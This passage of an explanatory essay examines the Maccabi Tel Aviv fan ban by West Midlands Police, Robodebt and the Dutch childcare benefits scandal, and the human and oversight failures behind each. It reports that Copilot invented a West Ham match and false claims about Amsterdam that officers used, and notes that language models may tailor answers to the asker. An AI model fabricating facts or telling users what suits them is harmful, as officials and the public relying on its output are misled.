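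The force already had better evidence in official Dutch reports, which its officers had reviewed. The reports confirmed, for example, that the person in the canal was a Maccabi supporter. Officers could have corrected Copilot's false claims by checking them against these reports. They may have accepted the claims because they suited the force's case, which would be an example of selective adherence.

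This explanation is uncertain because the order of events is unclear. The force at first planned to admit Maccabi's supporters and changed its mind after a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and a review of the Dutch reports. If officers asked Copilot about Amsterdam before then, its answer may have helped to create their belief, but if they asked afterwards, they may only have been looking for support. No one can establish exactly what the Dutch commanders told them either, because the officer on the call did not type up his handwritten notes until eight days later and then threw the originals away.

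People made some of the errors without AI. Guildford later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". The Dutch commanders thought it came from a remark they had made about the policing of an Israeli match in Paris. Copilot's invented match made a weak argument look stronger, but the report was unbalanced more because of how officers chose which claims to use and because they gave too little attention to the threat against the visiting fans.

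### Who found the errors

The force's dedicated intelligence structure should have checked the material, but officers did not put all of it through that structure. The commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report.

The safety advisory group did not catch the errors either. On 9 October its chair asked the force for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander replied with the inaccurate letter. The Home Affairs Committee thought the group should have questioned claims about events on the public record. The police and crime commissioner, the elected official who holds the chief constable to account, was no more sceptical. In December he told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, although in the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate's report that contradicted it.

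Journalists found many of the errors in November, after the match. The Sunday Times reported that the Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account. According to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026), the Jewish Chronicle also found that official Dutch reports contradicted the account.

MPs then tried to find out where the West Ham match had come from. On 1 December Guildford told them it came from "social media scraping" and denied that anyone had used AI. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the source was a Google search. But another member of the force told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford wrote to MPs on 12 January to correct his evidence and apologise, saying he had learned of the Copilot search only on 9 January.

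The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not misled it on purpose. It understood that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not told him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and he had five weeks after the first hearing to find out. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". If the force had recorded which claims came from AI, he could have given the right answer at the first hearing.

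The force's internal auditors found none of this. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, acknowledges that her team did no audit work on the match. She took the outside reviews into account and still gave "reasonable assurance" that the force's controls were good and adequate. Two of her team's 27 completed audits received the lowest rating, including one on information governance. She also identified poor record keeping as a common cause of problems across the force. A defensible overall rating for a large organisation can still give no warning of a serious failure in one of its operations.

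### Retirement and misconduct notices

On the day Cooke's letter appeared, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the House of Commons that she had lost confidence in Guildford. She could not dismiss him, as West Midlands News reported. She explained that any formal action was a matter for the police and crime commissioner, according to Parallel Parliament's *West Midlands Police Debate* (2026). When the MP Valerie Vaz asked who had signed off the decision, Mahmood replied that the final decision on the force's recommendation had been the chief constable's. Vaz published the exchange in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*.

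Guildford retired on 16 January 2026, before anyone had decided whether to discipline him. Wood reports that Guildford received £57,800 as compensation for loss of office. The commissioner's office said that this was three months' pay in place of notice, plus unused leave, and that a commissioner has no power to stop a chief constable from retiring. The alternative was to leave him in charge of the force until April.

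The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police in England and Wales, had meanwhile opened its own investigation. In August the IOPC (2026) announced that it had served notices on Guildford, three serving officers and a member of staff. The notices tell recipients that their conduct is under investigation. They are not findings of misconduct and do not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

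The IOPC sees an indication that three of the five may have committed gross misconduct. Guildford may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the report. A senior officer who took a lead role in compiling it allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. The member of staff allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The other two are senior officers under investigation for possible misconduct, partly over an alleged lack of balance towards Maccabi's supporters. The investigation covers the people who oversaw the report as well as a person who allegedly used the AI tool.

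The IOPC says the 24 October report "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, but Cooke dates the original decision to 16 October. The report may have helped to keep the ban in place, but it can't have caused it. This could affect how much blame the people who wrote it deserve.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends that the College of Policing update its intelligence guidance to cover AI and that chief constables make sure someone checks the quality of any risk assessment prepared with AI. It also recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare when they have used AI and have a person verify the output. West Midlands Police has gone further and banned AI from similar intelligence work. A ban would have kept out the false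 information Copilot invented, but it would not have preserved the notes of the Dutch call or drawn more attention to the threat against the visiting fans.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid. The software was rule-based and very simple. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not supply further evidence, it divided the annual figure by 26 and used the result as their income for every fortnight.

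Entitlement to benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the rest of the year. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate a debt she didn't owe.

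Before Robodebt, officials sometimes used averages, but they usually tried to get payslips from employers first. Under the scheme, people had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people.

The calculation was consistent, so the scheme had mechanical objectivity, but an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 left out this advice.

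Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects this finding. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and kept silent. Holmes called the scheme "crude and cruel". The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

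Several checks could have ended the scheme earlier. From 2017, members of the administrative tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages did not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the department did not appeal and kept issuing the same kind of debt to other people. The Ombudsman's office investigated in 2017, but Holmes found that officials had misled it. The scheme collapsed only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for the debt it claimed from Deanna Amato, a local government worker.

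Taxpayers bore most of the financial cost. In 2020 the government promised to repay about A$720 million. It paid a further A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, it agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval.

Individual officials faced much milder consequences much later. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The 12 included Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon. Both had already left the public service, so the inquiry could publish its findings about them but not impose a penalty. Officials who still worked there faced penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotion.

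The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. The anti-corruption commission's inspector found that its head had not removed himself far enough from that decision, even though he knew one of the six professionally. The anti-corruption commission opened an investigation in February 2025, more than five years after the Amato case.

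### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance and later checks whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a machine-learned model to score applications for the risk of error, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials got no information about why a score was high.

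The model was only one source of suspicion. After reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were claiming Dutch allowances, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. A special team began investigating childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. In 2014 it stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same agency in Eindhoven, without first examining each case. The Dutch data protection authority later found that officials had also used nationality when looking for organised fraud. People made these decisions, which would have been discriminatory even without a risk score.

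The tax authority and the courts applied the law in an all-or-nothing way. If a family received €10,000 for a year but could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share of the costs, the tax authority demanded the full €10,000 back. If officials decided that the parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, the authority also refused them an affordable payment plan. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this approach until October 2019, so courts often told parents who appealed that the authority had applied the law correctly.

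As in Australia, a lawyer inside government identified the problem early. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow her advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority over the same case that year, but the government accepted how serious the problem was only after two more years of work by parents, journalists and a few members of parliament. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of compensating the victims.

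*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary inquiry's report of December 2020, blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the next election and led the country until 2024. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality and €3.7 million for an illegal list of suspected fraudsters. The tax authority is part of the state, so both fines moved money between public accounts.

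Public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. They considered the tax authority immune from prosecution and saw no sign that individual officials had committed a crime. Most of the consequences were therefore political and financial. The government pays at least €30,000 to each parent it recognises as a victim, and by 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents. The total cost runs to billions of euros, and many families have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

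### Where better AI would have helped

A more accurate chatbot would have helped most in Birmingham. It would not have invented the match or, presumably, the false claims about Amsterdam. It might have exposed the force's own mistakes if an officer had asked it to compare the draft report with the Dutch sources. But a language model may tailor its answer to the person asking, as happened in AlgorithmWatch's tests. An officer who asked only for evidence against Maccabi's supporters could have received an accurate list and still written an equally one-sided report.

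In Australia, better AI would have changed little. A machine-learning system could have estimated each person's fortnightly income more accurately than a simple average, and so produced fewer false debts. But an estimate based on other people's working patterns would still not have shown what the woman in the example earned in a given fortnight. The agency needed actual pay records, which Australian employers have since begun to report every payday. The main failure was that senior officials and ministers went ahead without a lawful basis.

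In the Netherlands, a more accurate model could have harmed more families. It would have found more parents with €500 missing from their records, and the tax authority would have demanded the whole year's allowance back from each of them. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the checks more fairly, but the families also needed a proportionate law and officials who distinguished a mistake from fraud. Their losses were mainly the fault of parliament, the courts and the leaders of the tax authority.

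The three organisations already had information that could have prevented much of the harm. The English force had the Dutch reports, and both the Australian government and the Dutch tax authority had advice from their own lawyers. More monitoring of the software would have revealed little about the central problem, since Robodebt's program calculated its averages as its designers intended. The warnings needed to reach someone with the authority to stop the process and a duty to answer in writing. If the Cabinet had been required to see the legal advice, it could still have approved Robodebt, but its members could not have claimed afterwards that they were unaware of the advice.

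Senior officials could also easily leave before anyone judged their conduct. Guildford retired two days after the inspectorate's letter, and Campbell and Leon had left before the Australian inquiry reached its findings. Letting officials retire is reasonable, and removing a failing leader quickly may be worth three months' pay. But an inquiry into an official's conduct should continue after she leaves, with penalties that still affect her, such as a ban on returning to similar work. English police law allows this for former officers in serious cases, so Guildford could still face a misconduct hearing if the IOPC decides he has a case to answer.
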